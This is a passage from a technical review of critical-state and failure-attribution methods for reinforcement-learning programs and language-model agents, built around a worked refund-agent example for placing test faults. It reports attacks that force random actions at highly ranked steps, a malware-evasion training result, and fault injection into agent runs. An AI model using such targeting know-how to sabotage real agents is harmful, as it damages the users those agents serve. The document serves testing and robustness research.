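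In the main task, the agent must steer past a drain that pulls it in. The pull is stronger than the agent's maximum force, so a slow agent that enters can't escape. Shaik and Venkataraman also built a reversible twin with the same layout and rewards, in which the pull is only 80% of the agent's maximum force. They trained programs continuously, without anyone resetting the environment. At ρ = 1, nearly all test runs of three methods for this kind of training, including the one from *Leave no Trace*, ended in a permanent trap, compared with none in the twin.

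They conclude that irreversibility causes the collapse. But their measure counts only runs that end in an irreversible state, and the twin's drain is not one, so the zero follows partly from the measure's definition. Comparing how often the agents complete the task in each version would be more informative.

A second pair of environments provides better evidence. In both, a robot arm pushes an object across a table, but in one, a shelf within the arm's reach catches the object if it falls. The object falls off the table equally often in both, so only the consequence of the mistake differs. Without the shelf, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the goal moved closer to the edge.

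A tester could build a similar pair for the refund agent by making two copies of the shop with the same tools, but with the tool for canceling payments working in only one of them. Suppose a false price lowers the success rate from 0.95 to 0.80 where canceling works and to 0.40 where it doesn't. The permanence of the payment then accounts for 0.40 of the total loss of 0.55. If the agent never tries to cancel, the two copies give the same result, and its failure to check the payment is the more pressing problem.

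The robot arm also shows why a fault at the irreversible step itself may come too late. A learned monitor predicted falls with an AUROC of at least 0.97 at all but the easiest setting. Yet at ρ = 0.8, the object ended up out of reach in 95% of runs with or without the monitor's intervention, because it was already sliding and the arm couldn't get in front of it. In the refund task, the payment is the last chance to catch a wrong sum, so a false price has to reach the agent before step 6. A false confirmation after the payment instead tests whether the agent checks that the money arrived.

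### A transcript that only grows

None of these measures works on a language-model agent's transcript. Because a transcript only grows, unreachability is 1 at every step, and the longer of two transcripts from the same run is always the later one. Grinsztajn and colleagues compare only observations close together in time because the order of distant ones can be obvious. This doesn't help with transcripts, since the order of two neighboring ones is just as obvious.

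The tester has to apply the measure to the world outside the transcript and choose which parts of that world to track. A complete copy of the shop's database may include an access log that grows with every lookup, which would make even lookups count as irreversible. The tester could instead track only the money paid, the emails sent and the ticket's status.

| Step | Change | Pairs in the usual order | Result of telling an agent to undo it |
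|---|---|---|---|
| 3: find the order | None | No change to compare | Nothing to undo |
| 6: issue the refund | $40 paid | 100 of 100 | Succeeds only if Maria sends the money back |
| 7: email the customer | Message sent | 100 of 100 | Fails |
| 8: close the ticket | Status "closed" | 100 of 100 | Succeeds |

Precedence now distinguishes the lookup from the steps that change something, but the tester can only distinguish the ticket from the payment and the email by trying to undo them. Even that test can mislead if the tester checks only the records. If an agent deleted the email from the shop's outbox, the records would match their earlier state even though Maria had already read the message.

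Restoring the environment doesn't return the agent to its earlier state. For example, a false price at step 3 changes none of the tracked records, so the step scores zero for irreversibility even though the price stays in the agent's transcript.

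## Critical states in explainable reinforcement learning

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the behavior of trained programs understandable to people. A program may make thousands of decisions in a single run, far more than anyone wants to review. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) notes that when people explain their own behavior, they recount only the key decisions and causes. Researchers have therefore developed methods to pick out the few moments that best show what a program does and why it succeeds or fails.

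*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) summarizes a program's behavior by showing people the states with the largest value spread. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang et al., 2018) uses critical states to help people judge how far to trust a program. Both methods rely on the program's value estimates, whereas later methods learn which states are critical from the results of whole runs.

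### Predicting the result of a run

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the result of an episode (one complete run of a game) and then checks which steps the prediction relies on. The model needs only recorded states, actions and rewards.

A neural network first reads the episode and summarizes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then turns each summary into a number. It takes into account both how similar two steps are and how similar the episodes around them are. Finally, the model multiplies the number for each step by a weight and adds up the results:

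predicted result = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

Here f₁ is the number for the first step, w₁ is its weight, and T is the length of the episode. For games that end in a win or a loss, similar sums give the probability of each result. The steps with the largest weights count as the most important.

In the basic version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every episode, so w₅ is the importance of the fifth step regardless of what happens there. This can work in a game whose episodes unfold similarly. But if the refund agent needs two searches to find Maria's order, the agent works out the sum at the sixth step instead of the fifth. Guo and colleagues also describe a version whose weights depend on the episode. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reuses the EDGE model to defend reinforcement-learning agents against backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behavior.

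The Deep State Identifier of Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, needs even less information. It learns from video and the return alone, without knowing which actions the program took. One network predicts the return from the video. Another, the detector, gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and frames with low scores fade out. Training pushes the detector towards three goals:

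- the remaining frames should be enough to predict the return
- there should be as few of them as possible
- the frames that faded out should be useless for predicting the return

Liu and colleagues tested this in a grid of six rooms where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. They compared the detector's choices with states that people had marked as critical. The F1 score, which combines the share of the detector's choices that were right with the share of marked states it found, was 80% with all three goals and 69% with only the first. The detector's average score was 88% just before or after the agent opened the locked door. For other doors, it was 81% if the agent had the key and 67% if it didn't. Ordinary states averaged 54%, so the ranking is more informative than the score.

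A step can predict the result without having caused it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, where the program misses the ball, although the program may have been out of position for some time. In the refund task, a payment of $80 predicts failure almost perfectly, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier. The third goal of the Deep State Identifier makes this worse by pushing the detector to mark every step that reveals the amount. If the email to Maria mentions the $80, the detector will probably mark the email too, although it comes too late to change the payment.

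### Replacing actions at random

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates methods that learn from recorded runs, such as EDGE, from methods that interact with the environment. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach and measures importance by changing what the program does.

One method adds a second network, the mask, which takes the state at each step as input and outputs 0 or 1. The agent takes its own action if the output is 0 and a different, randomly chosen action if it is 1. Training changes only the mask, not the agent. The mask learns to replace actions while keeping the total reward about the same, so the steps it leaves alone are the important ones. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there.

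In the refund example, replacing the best action at step 3 (finding the order) with one of the other two lowers the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.69 on average, a loss of 0.11. At step 6 (issuing the refund), the same change lowers it from 0.95 to 0.465, a loss of 0.485. The mask should therefore be more likely to replace the action at step 3 than the one at step 6.

Formally, the mask minimizes the gap

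|η(masked) − η(original)|

where η is the expected total reward. It must also replace at least a set share of the actions, since otherwise it could reduce the gap to zero by replacing none.

The absolute value makes training unstable. If the masked program earns too little, an update that raises its reward may overshoot, and the next update has to lower it again. Cheng and colleagues limit each update to prevent this. Suppose the original program earns 90 points and the masked one 70. The next masked version may earn anything between 70 and 110, because every value in that range is at least as close to 90 as 70 is. In theory the gap never grows, although the actual training only approximates these limits.

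Across ten games, the masked program's reward differed from the original's by 5% on average and 15% at most. This is weak evidence by itself, because a mask that replaced no actions would produce no difference, and in five of the games the training gave no weight to replacing more actions.

The steps the mask left alone are more convincing. In a robot penalty shootout, it marked the kick as important but not the flight of the ball. In the strategy game StarCraft II, it marked the early decisions about what to build but not the end of the game, when the program's army was attacking automatically and would have won without further orders.

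Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of two important states can cancel out. Suppose a random action lowers the refund agent's chance of success by 0.10 at one step and raises it by 0.10 at another, where the agent usually misreads the returns policy. If the mask replaces both actions, the reward stays about the same, so neither step looks important.

### A bonus for masking

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the objective by assuming that a random action is never better on average than the program's own. The masked program then can't outperform the original, so the absolute value is unnecessary. The mask simply maximizes the reward plus a bonus for every action it replaces:

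R′ = R + α × m

Here m is 1 if the mask replaces the action and 0 otherwise. If each step is considered separately, the mask should replace an action when the resulting loss of reward is less than the bonus α. With α = 0.2, it would replace the refund agent's action at step 3, where the loss is 0.11, but not at step 6, where it is 0.485. In tests, the new version's explanations were about as good as StateMask's, and it took 16.8% less time to train.

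The assumption fails wherever the program's usual action is worse than a random one. The mask then gains both reward and a bonus by replacing that action, so the step looks unimportant. There was already some evidence of this problem in the StateMask experiments, where Cheng and colleagues' objective explained poorly trained programs better than one that simply maximized the masked program's reward. The simplified version is therefore a poor choice for a developer looking for an agent's existing weaknesses, but it is less of a problem for a tester who starts from tasks the agent can already do.

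Both versions replace many actions in the same run, but a tester may inject only one fault. Suppose the refund agent checks the amount twice before paying, and either check would catch a mistake. The mask can replace one check but not both, so it marks the other as important. A single fault at that check would do no harm, because the agent would still catch the mistake at the other check.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, train a mask for the opposite goal, which is to lower the program's reward as much as possible while replacing only a limited number of actions. They use it to train an opponent to concentrate on the states where the program is most vulnerable. This goal is closer to what a tester needs. With a limit of one action, such a mask would be trained to select the step where a single random action does the most harm, and this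 training would not favor either of the two checks.

### The fidelity test

In most games nobody knows which states are truly critical, so Guo and colleagues devised a test of whether an explanation points to the right steps:

1. Take a recorded episode and select its highest-ranked steps, such as the top 10%.
2. Find the longest unbroken sequence among them.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that sequence, take random actions until its end, and let the program finish the game.
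4. Compare the new result with the original.

The StateMask experiments used the score

fidelity = ln(|d| / d_max) − ln(l / L)

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the sequence, and L is the length of the episode. A higher score is better. The original EDGE score has the opposite sign.

This is already a crude fault-placement experiment, since it disturbs a run at a chosen point and measures how much the result changes. But unlike a fault, it replaces the program's actions directly.

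The score measures the change in reward per disturbed step, which can hide how much harm was done. Suppose an episode has 200 steps. One method selects a sequence of 10 steps, and random actions in those steps change the reward by half the maximum. Another selects 2 steps, and the reward changes by a tenth of the maximum. Both methods score ln 10, or about 2.3, although the program lost five times as much reward in the first case. Because the score uses the absolute value of the change, a disturbance that helps the program counts as much as one that harms it.

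StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games. The test favors it, however, because the mask learned from the effects of random actions, which the test also measures, while EDGE learned only to predict results.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people to compare videos of the penalty shootout in which four methods had highlighted the critical moments. StateMask's choices best matched intuition for 71% of them when the program played almost optimally, and for 59% when it played less well. This is useful evidence for a method meant to explain behavior to people, but intuition can't show where a disturbance would do the most harm.

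### Attacks on the highest-ranked steps

The same researchers also attacked programs by forcing random actions at the highest-ranked steps, and measured the drop in win rate. This drop is easier to interpret than the fidelity score because every method disturbs the same share of steps. The table shows it in percentage points for four of the games.

| Game | Steps attacked | EDGE | State value | Lazy gap | StateMask |
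|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10% | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| Pong | 30% | 71.1 | 70.1 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10% | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30% | 11.7 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Breakthrough | 10% | 6.5 | 18.0 | 18.9 | 88.7 |
| Breakthrough | 30% | 26.3 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 98.3 |
| StarCraft II | 10% | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |
| StarCraft II | 30% | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

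The lazy gap is the best action value minus the average action value. The state-value method chooses the states with the highest expected return. Cheng and colleagues cite *HIGHLIGHTS* as a source for this method, but *HIGHLIGHTS* uses the value spread, so the table doesn't show how well the *HIGHLIGHTS* method would have done. Like Kos and Song's rule, the state-value method can favor moments when little can still go wrong, which could explain why it did almost no damage in Pong at 10%.

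The choice of steps mattered most when the attack disturbed few of them. With 30% of the steps disturbed, all four methods did equally well in StarCraft II, and three of them did equally well in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one robot tries to run past another. A test of fault placement should therefore use few faults, because with many faults even a poor method may look good. All of these attacks disturbed more than one step.

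The EDGE results also depend heavily on the setup. Guo and colleagues reported a drop of 35.1 points in You-Shall-Not-Pass when they attacked 30 steps per game, far more than in the table.

None of these comparisons includes steps chosen at random. Liu and colleagues include a random baseline for Pong, again with 30 attacked states, or about 15% of their 200-step recordings of the game. Attacking random states lowered the win rate by 54.9 points, though the paper prints this figure without a minus sign, apparently by mistake. Attacking the states chosen by the Deep State Identifier lowered it by 77.7 points when the identifier was trained on one policy and by 85.9 when it was trained on several.

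EDGE had achieved 65.5 points, and the four methods that Guo and colleagues compared it with had achieved between 19.9 and 30.3. If these results are comparable, EDGE did only about 11 points more damage than random choice, and the other four methods did much less than random choice. Liu and colleagues copied the older figures instead of running those methods again, so the comparison is tentative. Even so, it shows why researchers should compare a method for placing faults with random placement as well as with other methods.

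They then attacked policies that the detector had never seen. The table gives the drop in win rate in percentage points.

| Policy attacked | Random states | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 54.9 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| New random seed | 63.3 | 30.7 | 85.5 |
| New length of training | 50.2 | 30.6 | 83.7 |
| New network design | 49.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |

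A detector trained on one policy did worse than random choice on every new kind of policy, even one that differed only in its random seed. Training on several policies solved most of the problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that each policy visits its own range of states, and that several policies together cover more of the game.

### Restarting training at critical states

Researchers have also used critical states to improve programs. Guo and colleagues replayed lost games, tried random actions at the critical steps, and gave the program a lookup table of the actions that led to wins. Cheng and colleagues instead restarted the game at the critical steps and continued training from there. The gains were small. The lookup table raised the share of games won by at most 3 percentage points, as did restarting in most of the games tested.

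In RICE, Cheng and colleagues found that restarting only from critical states can make a program worse. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the program practices in such a narrow range of situations that it does badly elsewhere. RICE instead starts some training episodes from a critical state and the rest from the usual beginning, and also rewards the program for reaching unfamiliar states. The table shows the results for four of the eight tasks. The malware result is the percentage of the time that the program evades a detector, and the other results are rewards.

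| Task | Before | Critical starts only | Mixture with random states | Mixture with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defense | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Malware | 42.2 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |
| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

Starting only from critical states reduced performance in two of the eight tasks, driving and network defense. The mixture with critical states did best in all eight, although its lead was tiny for the hopping robot. The last two columns differ only in how the restart states were chosen, so the choice of state can matter a great deal.

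The comparison with starting only from critical states is less clear, because RICE also adds the reward for unfamiliar states. A separate experiment varied only the share of episodes that began at a critical state. Performance was low at 0% and 100%, and best at 25% or 50%. Developers who train agents on faults may also get low performance if they place every fault at a critical step, which is a reason to mix targeted faults with uniformly placed ones.

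Cheng and colleagues point out that a program may already know the best action in a critical state, in which case more practice there teaches it little. Torrey and Taylor had a similar problem with advice. Cheng and colleagues' mask measures how much the program would lose by acting at random, and this loss can be large because the program has learned to act well.

### From game actions to free text

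Random replacement is simple when a program chooses from a fixed list, such as the six actions in Pong, but has no clear meaning for free text. At the refund step (step 6), a tester could replace the agent's tool call with random tokens. The payment service would reject the call, the agent would try again, and the loss would be close to zero.

The tester could instead sample from the agent until it did something other than pay $40 at once. If the agent splits the payment in 2% of runs and pays $80 in 1%, two thirds of the replacements would be split payments, and the average loss would be 0.33. Always replacing the action with an $80 payment would raise the loss to 0.95. The same step can therefore look harmless or highly critical depending on how the tester defines a random action.

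Training a mask also takes many runs. The StateMask experiments trained masks for 20,000 steps in Pong, 20 million in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 80 million in StarCraft II. For an eight-step refund task, even 20,000 steps would take 2,500 runs, each with several calls to a language model and a fresh copy of the shop. The copy is needed because a random action might pay or email a real customer.

EDGE and the Deep State Identifier avoid both problems because they learn from recordings and don't replace any actions during training. In principle, transcript steps could replace video frames. But the Deep State Identifier learned from 2,000 recordings of the grid task and 21,500 of Pong, while the Toolathlon data that Lee analyzed contain about 65 runs per task. A tester would also have to intervene on the steps that predict failure to check whether they cause it.

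A tester might need fewer runs to answer a narrower question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes HXP, a method that looks for the actions that mattered most for a chosen condition at the end of a sequence. If the condition for the refund agent were that it has found the right order, the tester would have to examine only the first three steps.

The results for unseen policies are another reason not to reuse an agent's scores after it has changed, and they also suggest that one agent's scores may not apply to another. Training a detector on runs by many different models might make it more general, as training on several policies did in Pong. But the Pong policies all produced the same kind of image, while language models differ in their wording and the order in which they call tools, so a detector may not transfer as well.

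The Deep State Identifier could also help a tester see what a fault does. Liu and colleagues trained it to distinguish two policies that both reached the goal, one of which always entered a wrong room on the way. The detector scored the states inside that room highest. A tester could likewise train it on runs with and without a fault, hiding the faulty reply so that the detector had to rely on changes in the agent's behavior.

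## Finding decisive steps by replay

Most language-model agents come without estimates of their action values, but a tester who can save and restore the agent's environment can estimate them. The tester returns to a step in a recorded run, substitutes an action, and lets the same agent continue to the end. The tester repeats this several times and uses the share of continuations that succeed as an estimate of the action's value.

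At step 6 of the refund task, the tester would repeatedly restore the run to the point just before the payment, force a payment of $80, and count how often Maria still ends up with the right sum. The tester would then do the same with a payment of $40. If 19 of 20 runs succeed after the $40 payment and none after the $80 payment, the estimated success rates are 0.95 and 0.

Both sets of continuations have to start from the same transcript and the same hidden state of the agent's tools, such as internal counters. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, replay the choices of agents that search for evidence to answer questions, and distinguish this hidden state from the history that the agent has seen. Suppose the payment service rejects a second refund on the same order. If the tester rewound the transcript but not the payment records, the service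 would reject the $40 payment in every replay, and the right action would look like a mistake.

The estimate also depends on which agent finishes the run. A stronger model might notice an $80 refund and ask Maria to return the extra money, so the mistake would look less serious than it is for the agent under test. Meng and colleagues therefore use the same frozen version of the agent for both continuations.

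### How many runs it takes

If an action succeeds with probability p, an estimate from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When two actions both succeed about half the time, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of √(0.5/n). For a difference of 0.2 to equal two standard errors,

2√(0.5/n) = 0.2, so n = 50.

At 50 runs per action, comparing three actions at each of 30 steps would take 30 × 3 × 50 = 4,500 runs. If the true difference is exactly 0.2, the tester would still miss about half of such cases, because the measured difference will fall below 0.2 about half the time. Catching 80% of them takes nearly 100 runs per action.

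These figures apply in full only to the first step. A replay from the middle of a run generates just the second half, although the language model still has to read everything before it. Large differences, such as between $40 and $80, also take far fewer runs to detect. Meng and colleagues reduce the number of runs further by using the same random draws in both continuations where they can, so some of the luck cancels out.

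Too few runs also inflate the value spread. If three actions all succeed half the time, the highest and lowest estimates from 8 runs each will differ by about 0.30 on average. Among 30 such steps, about five will show a spread of 0.5 or more.

A tester can save runs by screening every step with 8 runs per action and then measuring only the five highest-ranked steps with 50 runs per action. That takes 720 + 750 = 1,470 runs instead of 4,500. The second round must use only new runs, because the top steps in the first round ranked highest partly by chance.

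### Choosing the alternatives

The alternatives should be actions that the agent, or a fault, would plausibly produce. If the tester included a ruinous action available at every step, such as deleting the shop's order records, the value spread would rank steps by how well the run was going, much as Kos and Song's state-value rule does.

The simplest way to find plausible actions is to sample several from the agent itself at the step. The tester then replays each one. But if the agent pays $80 in only 1% of runs, the tester would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing that payment at least once. Sampling after the agent has read a faulty reply is more efficient, because the samples then include the mistakes that the fault provokes, at the rate it provokes them. For a run that has already failed, a stronger model can suggest better actions.

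The choice of alternative shouldn't depend on the action it is compared with. Suppose the tester compares the customer record at step 3 (value 0.80) with a search by date (0.78). In another run the agent opens the latest lamp order (0.60), and the tester compares this with closing the ticket unanswered (0). The customer record scores 0.02 and the lamp order 0.60, although the lamp order is the worse action. If the tester compared both with the average of the three ordinary actions, about 0.73, they would score 0.07 and −0.13.

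Meng and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the alternative only from what the agent knew before it acted. They define the credit for an action as its value minus the average value of the alternatives:

Δ(h,a) = Q(h,a) − B(h)

Here h is the history before the action, and B(h) is the average value of an alternative drawn from that history. They prove that training on this credit pushes the agent in the right direction on average. If B(h) depended on the chosen action, training could push the agent in the wrong direction.

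Grouping alternatives that mean the same thing reduces the number to replay, but the same words may mean different things in different situations. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, illustrate this with a text game in which option 2 is to hide when a bear appears in one scene, but to face a lion in another. A method based on tokens would predict that an agent that hid from the bear would probably face the lion, because both actions are option 2. Pona and colleagues instead describe each action by its meaning, such as "cautious", and base their predictions on that description.

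They warn against categories that are too coarse or too fine. For the refund agent, "issues a refund" would put a $40 refund and an $80 refund in the same category, while categorizing by exact text would make every email a separate action. With categories in between, the tester needs only a few categories of alternative actions per step and can replay several wordings from each.

### Replaying a missing document

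A tester who cares about only one fault does not need substitute actions. The tester can change what the environment returned, let the agent choose its response, and compare the results with those of unchanged replays.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did something similar with a search agent. The agent answered questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each document the agent had read, they replayed the rest of the run with that document deleted from the search results. They then scored the effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search, and the number of turns.

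To answer one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention a party. The agent still needed the passage because it needed her name for its next search.

Across 23,322 such deletions, the effect on the run had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document helped a model given only that document and the question. About 36% of the documents looked useless on their own, but the agent did worse without them. That share is probably too high, because any harm counted, including a slightly worse search that didn't affect the answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that the usefulness scores were unevenly distributed, which limits what the comparison can show. Still, a tester who corrupted only the search results that contain the answer would miss passages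 like the one about Linda Lingle.

### The earliest correction that saves the run

Failure attribution researchers often use Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition of the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would save the run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also uses the earliest step that caused the failure.

The formal definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues assumes that later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this adjustment would also repair every later mistake, so correcting the first of two independent errors would always save the run. In a replay, the agent chooses its own later actions and may well repeat the second error.

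A search for one decisive step can therefore find nothing when two errors both need fixing. The tester could replay the run with two corrections at a time, but a run of 30 steps has 435 pairs of steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps in a run to count as causes of the failure, and records a reason and a better action for each one.

The strict definition also treats the result of a correction as certain. Suppose correcting a step raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.60. With a single replay, the tester would label the step decisive 60% of the time. With repeated replays, the tester can report the gain in the chance of success, 0.50, instead of a yes or no.

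*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch an error and misses it, the missed check is the decisive step. Suppose the refund agent writes "$80" at step 5, and a separate checker approves the amount before payment. The agent's arithmetic is decisive under the first definition, and the checker's approval is decisive under the second. Someone placing faults can use both definitions, the first to see that a false price belongs before the arithmetic, and the second to see that the fault will test the checker.

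Replay can locate the point of no return without testing alternative actions. The tester continues the run unchanged from each step and looks for where the success rate drops. The agent might succeed in 90% of the continuations that start just before step 5 but in only 5% of those that start after it has written "$80". With 50 continuations per step, a 30-step run takes 1,500 continuations, a third of the number needed to compare three actions at each step.

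### How AgenTracer labels the decisive step

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used replay to label more than 2,000 runs by six multi-agent systems. The tasks covered programming, mathematics and general research questions. They treated failed and successful runs differently.

For a failed run, a model called the analyzer receives the transcript, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to the agent's action, and the system replays the run from there. The decisive error is the first step whose correction leads to success.

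To inject a fault into a successful run, the method picks K steps at random, has a model corrupt the action at one of them, and replays the rest of the run. If the run still succeeds, the method tries another of the K steps. The search stops at the first corruption that makes the run fail, and that corruption supplies the label.

AgenTracer therefore labels whichever of the randomly chosen steps breaks the run first, and doesn't look for the step where a fault would do the most harm. This is a sensible way to produce varied training examples, but it doesn't help a tester beat random placement. The faults also replace the agent's own actions, whereas a tester of the refund agent would change a tool's reply.

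The published algorithm replays each changed step only once, so luck can produce false labels. Suppose a failed run would succeed 30% of the time if the agent tried again from any of its first steps. Even if the analyzer's corrections had no effect, the method would place the decisive error in the first three steps about 66% of the time. In successful runs, if 10% of continuations fail anyway, testing five harmless changes would produce a false label 41% of the time. Repeating the replay, with and without the change, would remove most of these errors but require many more runs.

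Another risk is that the analyzer, which has access to the solution, could hint at the answer in an early "correction" and make the run succeed even if the original action was harmless. *AgenTracer* describes its corrections as fixing the local error without revealing the whole solution, which doesn't rule out partial hints. Because the search starts at the first step and stops at the first success, such hints would also shift the labels towards the beginning of the run.

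### Judges that read without replaying

Replaying every step takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use a language model to identify the decisive step from the transcript. In *DeFA* (2026), for example, a model judges, without running anything, whether a correct action was possible at each suspicious step and whether that action would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the model picks the one that explains the failure most directly, which may not be the earliest.

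To measure how well such judges do, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failures by teams of agents. An algorithm designed most of the teams for particular questions, and people designed one for general use. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which the judge names the exact step that human experts marked.

In tests, GPT-4o looked for the error in three ways: reading the whole transcript at once, reading one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. Reading one step at a time did best, with an average step accuracy of 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random choice by the same calculation. Reading the whole transcript at once did worse than random choice on the algorithm-designed teams.

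Later judges did better. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its replay labels and compared it with larger models, and *FALAT* (2026) used the dependencies between steps to guide the judge's search. The table gives step accuracy in percent. The judges in the second, third and fourth rows did not see the correct answer to the task.

| Judge | Measured by | Algorithm-designed teams | Hand-designed team |
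|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | *AgenTracer* | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| Model trained on replay labels | *AgenTracer* | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| FALAT | *FALAT* | 46.0 | 29.1 |

The best judge in the table misses more than half of the marked steps. Those of the hand-designed team are harder to find partly because its transcripts are longer, with up to 130 steps compared with at most 10 for the algorithm-designed teams. All three GPT-4o methods had close to zero accuracy on transcripts of 93 steps or more.

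A judge can still narrow the search. When GPT-4o read the whole transcript, it picked a step within five of the marked one in 43% of the hand-designed team's failures. It was also better at finding patterns across many runs than at explaining a single run. All three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A tester could similarly use a judge to find which kinds of tool call tend to precede failures, then use replay to choose among the individual steps.

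Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, have three evaluators review a judge's answer and use the evaluators' comments to train the judge further. Their system, AgentLocate, reached a step accuracy of up to 38.1% on the algorithm-designed teams. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests a test set of 42 failures, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 53%. In the same comparison, AgenTracer never exceeded 11.9%, far below the result in its own paper, which makes numbers hard to compare across these studies.

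Xia and colleagues object that replay gives unstable answers, because changing one step also changes the later prompts, tool replies and interactions between agents. A single replay is indeed unreliable, but repeated replays at least measure how much the result varies, while a judge that reads only the original run has no information about those later changes. Their stronger argument concerns time and money. On the hand-designed team, AgentLocate took 315 seconds and $0.15, compared with 6,752 seconds and $3.20 for AgenTracer, including training.

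Xia and colleagues also found that judges often blame agents that retrieve information or check results late in the run. These agents cause many failures, but earlier mistakes also first become visible in their steps. In the refund task, such a judge might blame the $80 payment instead of the misread price that led to it.

### What the human labels can support

All these accuracies depend on the human labels. The three experts behind Who&When spent about 84 hours labeling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, not by replaying the runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* likewise describes step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

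Who&When also records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a new set of 220 failures with complete records and working copies of the systems. Experts first chose the decisive steps independently, with an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

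With the complete records, the best judge without replay had a step accuracy of 30.3%, compared with about 17% when it was given only the agents' output. When the judge could also rerun the system to test its hypotheses, accuracy rose to 33.3%. That is 73 correct steps instead of 67, calculated from the percentages for the three systems.

Replay may be more useful than that small gain suggests. If the experts marked the wrong step and a rerun identified the right one, the judge would lose a point for a correct answer. A fairer test would force a different action at the step the experts chose, and separately at the step the judge chose, and count how often each change made the run succeed.

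### A judge to filter and replay to check

Critical Step Optimization, or CSO, uses a judge only to decide which steps are worth replaying. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, developed it to train an 8-billion-parameter research agent. The idea came partly from the finding that learning concentrates on high-entropy tokens, but CSO doesn't use entropy to choose steps. It works on failed runs in four stages:

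1. At every step, a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions.
2. The same model scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the agent's action scores low, with a threshold of 0.45, and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
3. The system replays the run with each high-scoring alternative, and the original agent finishes it. If the run succeeds, the step counts as a verified critical step.
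4. Training makes the agent more likely to choose the successful alternative there and less likely to repeat its original action.

It matters that the original agent finishes the run, because an alternative is useful only if that agent can follow it up. For example, a clever search query is of little use if the agent can't make sense of the results.

After training, the agent scored 49.5% on GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 research questions, up from 35.9% and slightly above GPT-4.1's 45.6%. On XBench-DeepSearch, another set of research tasks, its score rose from 23 to 29.

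Li, Zeng and colleagues also trained agents without the filter or without the replay.

| Method | Training pairs | Score on GAIA-Text-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and replay | 671 | 49.5% |
| Replay only | 1,967 | 48.5% |
| Judge only | 4,126 | 43.6% |

The first two rows differ by about one question, so the judge had little effect on the final score. Its main benefit was reducing the number of replays. Replay had a larger effect, since the agent scored about six points lower when only the judge had approved the training pairs.

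If all three versions started from the same failed runs, the numbers of pairs imply that replay rejected about 84% of the pairs the judge had approved, and that the judge discarded about two thirds of the alternatives that would have passed replay. A tester who relied on such a filter would save a lot of computing but miss many steps where a different action might change the result.

Li, Zeng and colleagues say that CSO supervises only 16% of the steps. They may mean 16% of the judge's candidates rather than of all steps, because 671 of the 4,126 candidates survived, which is also 16%. Either way, the figure isn't an estimate of how common decisive steps are in an agent's runs.

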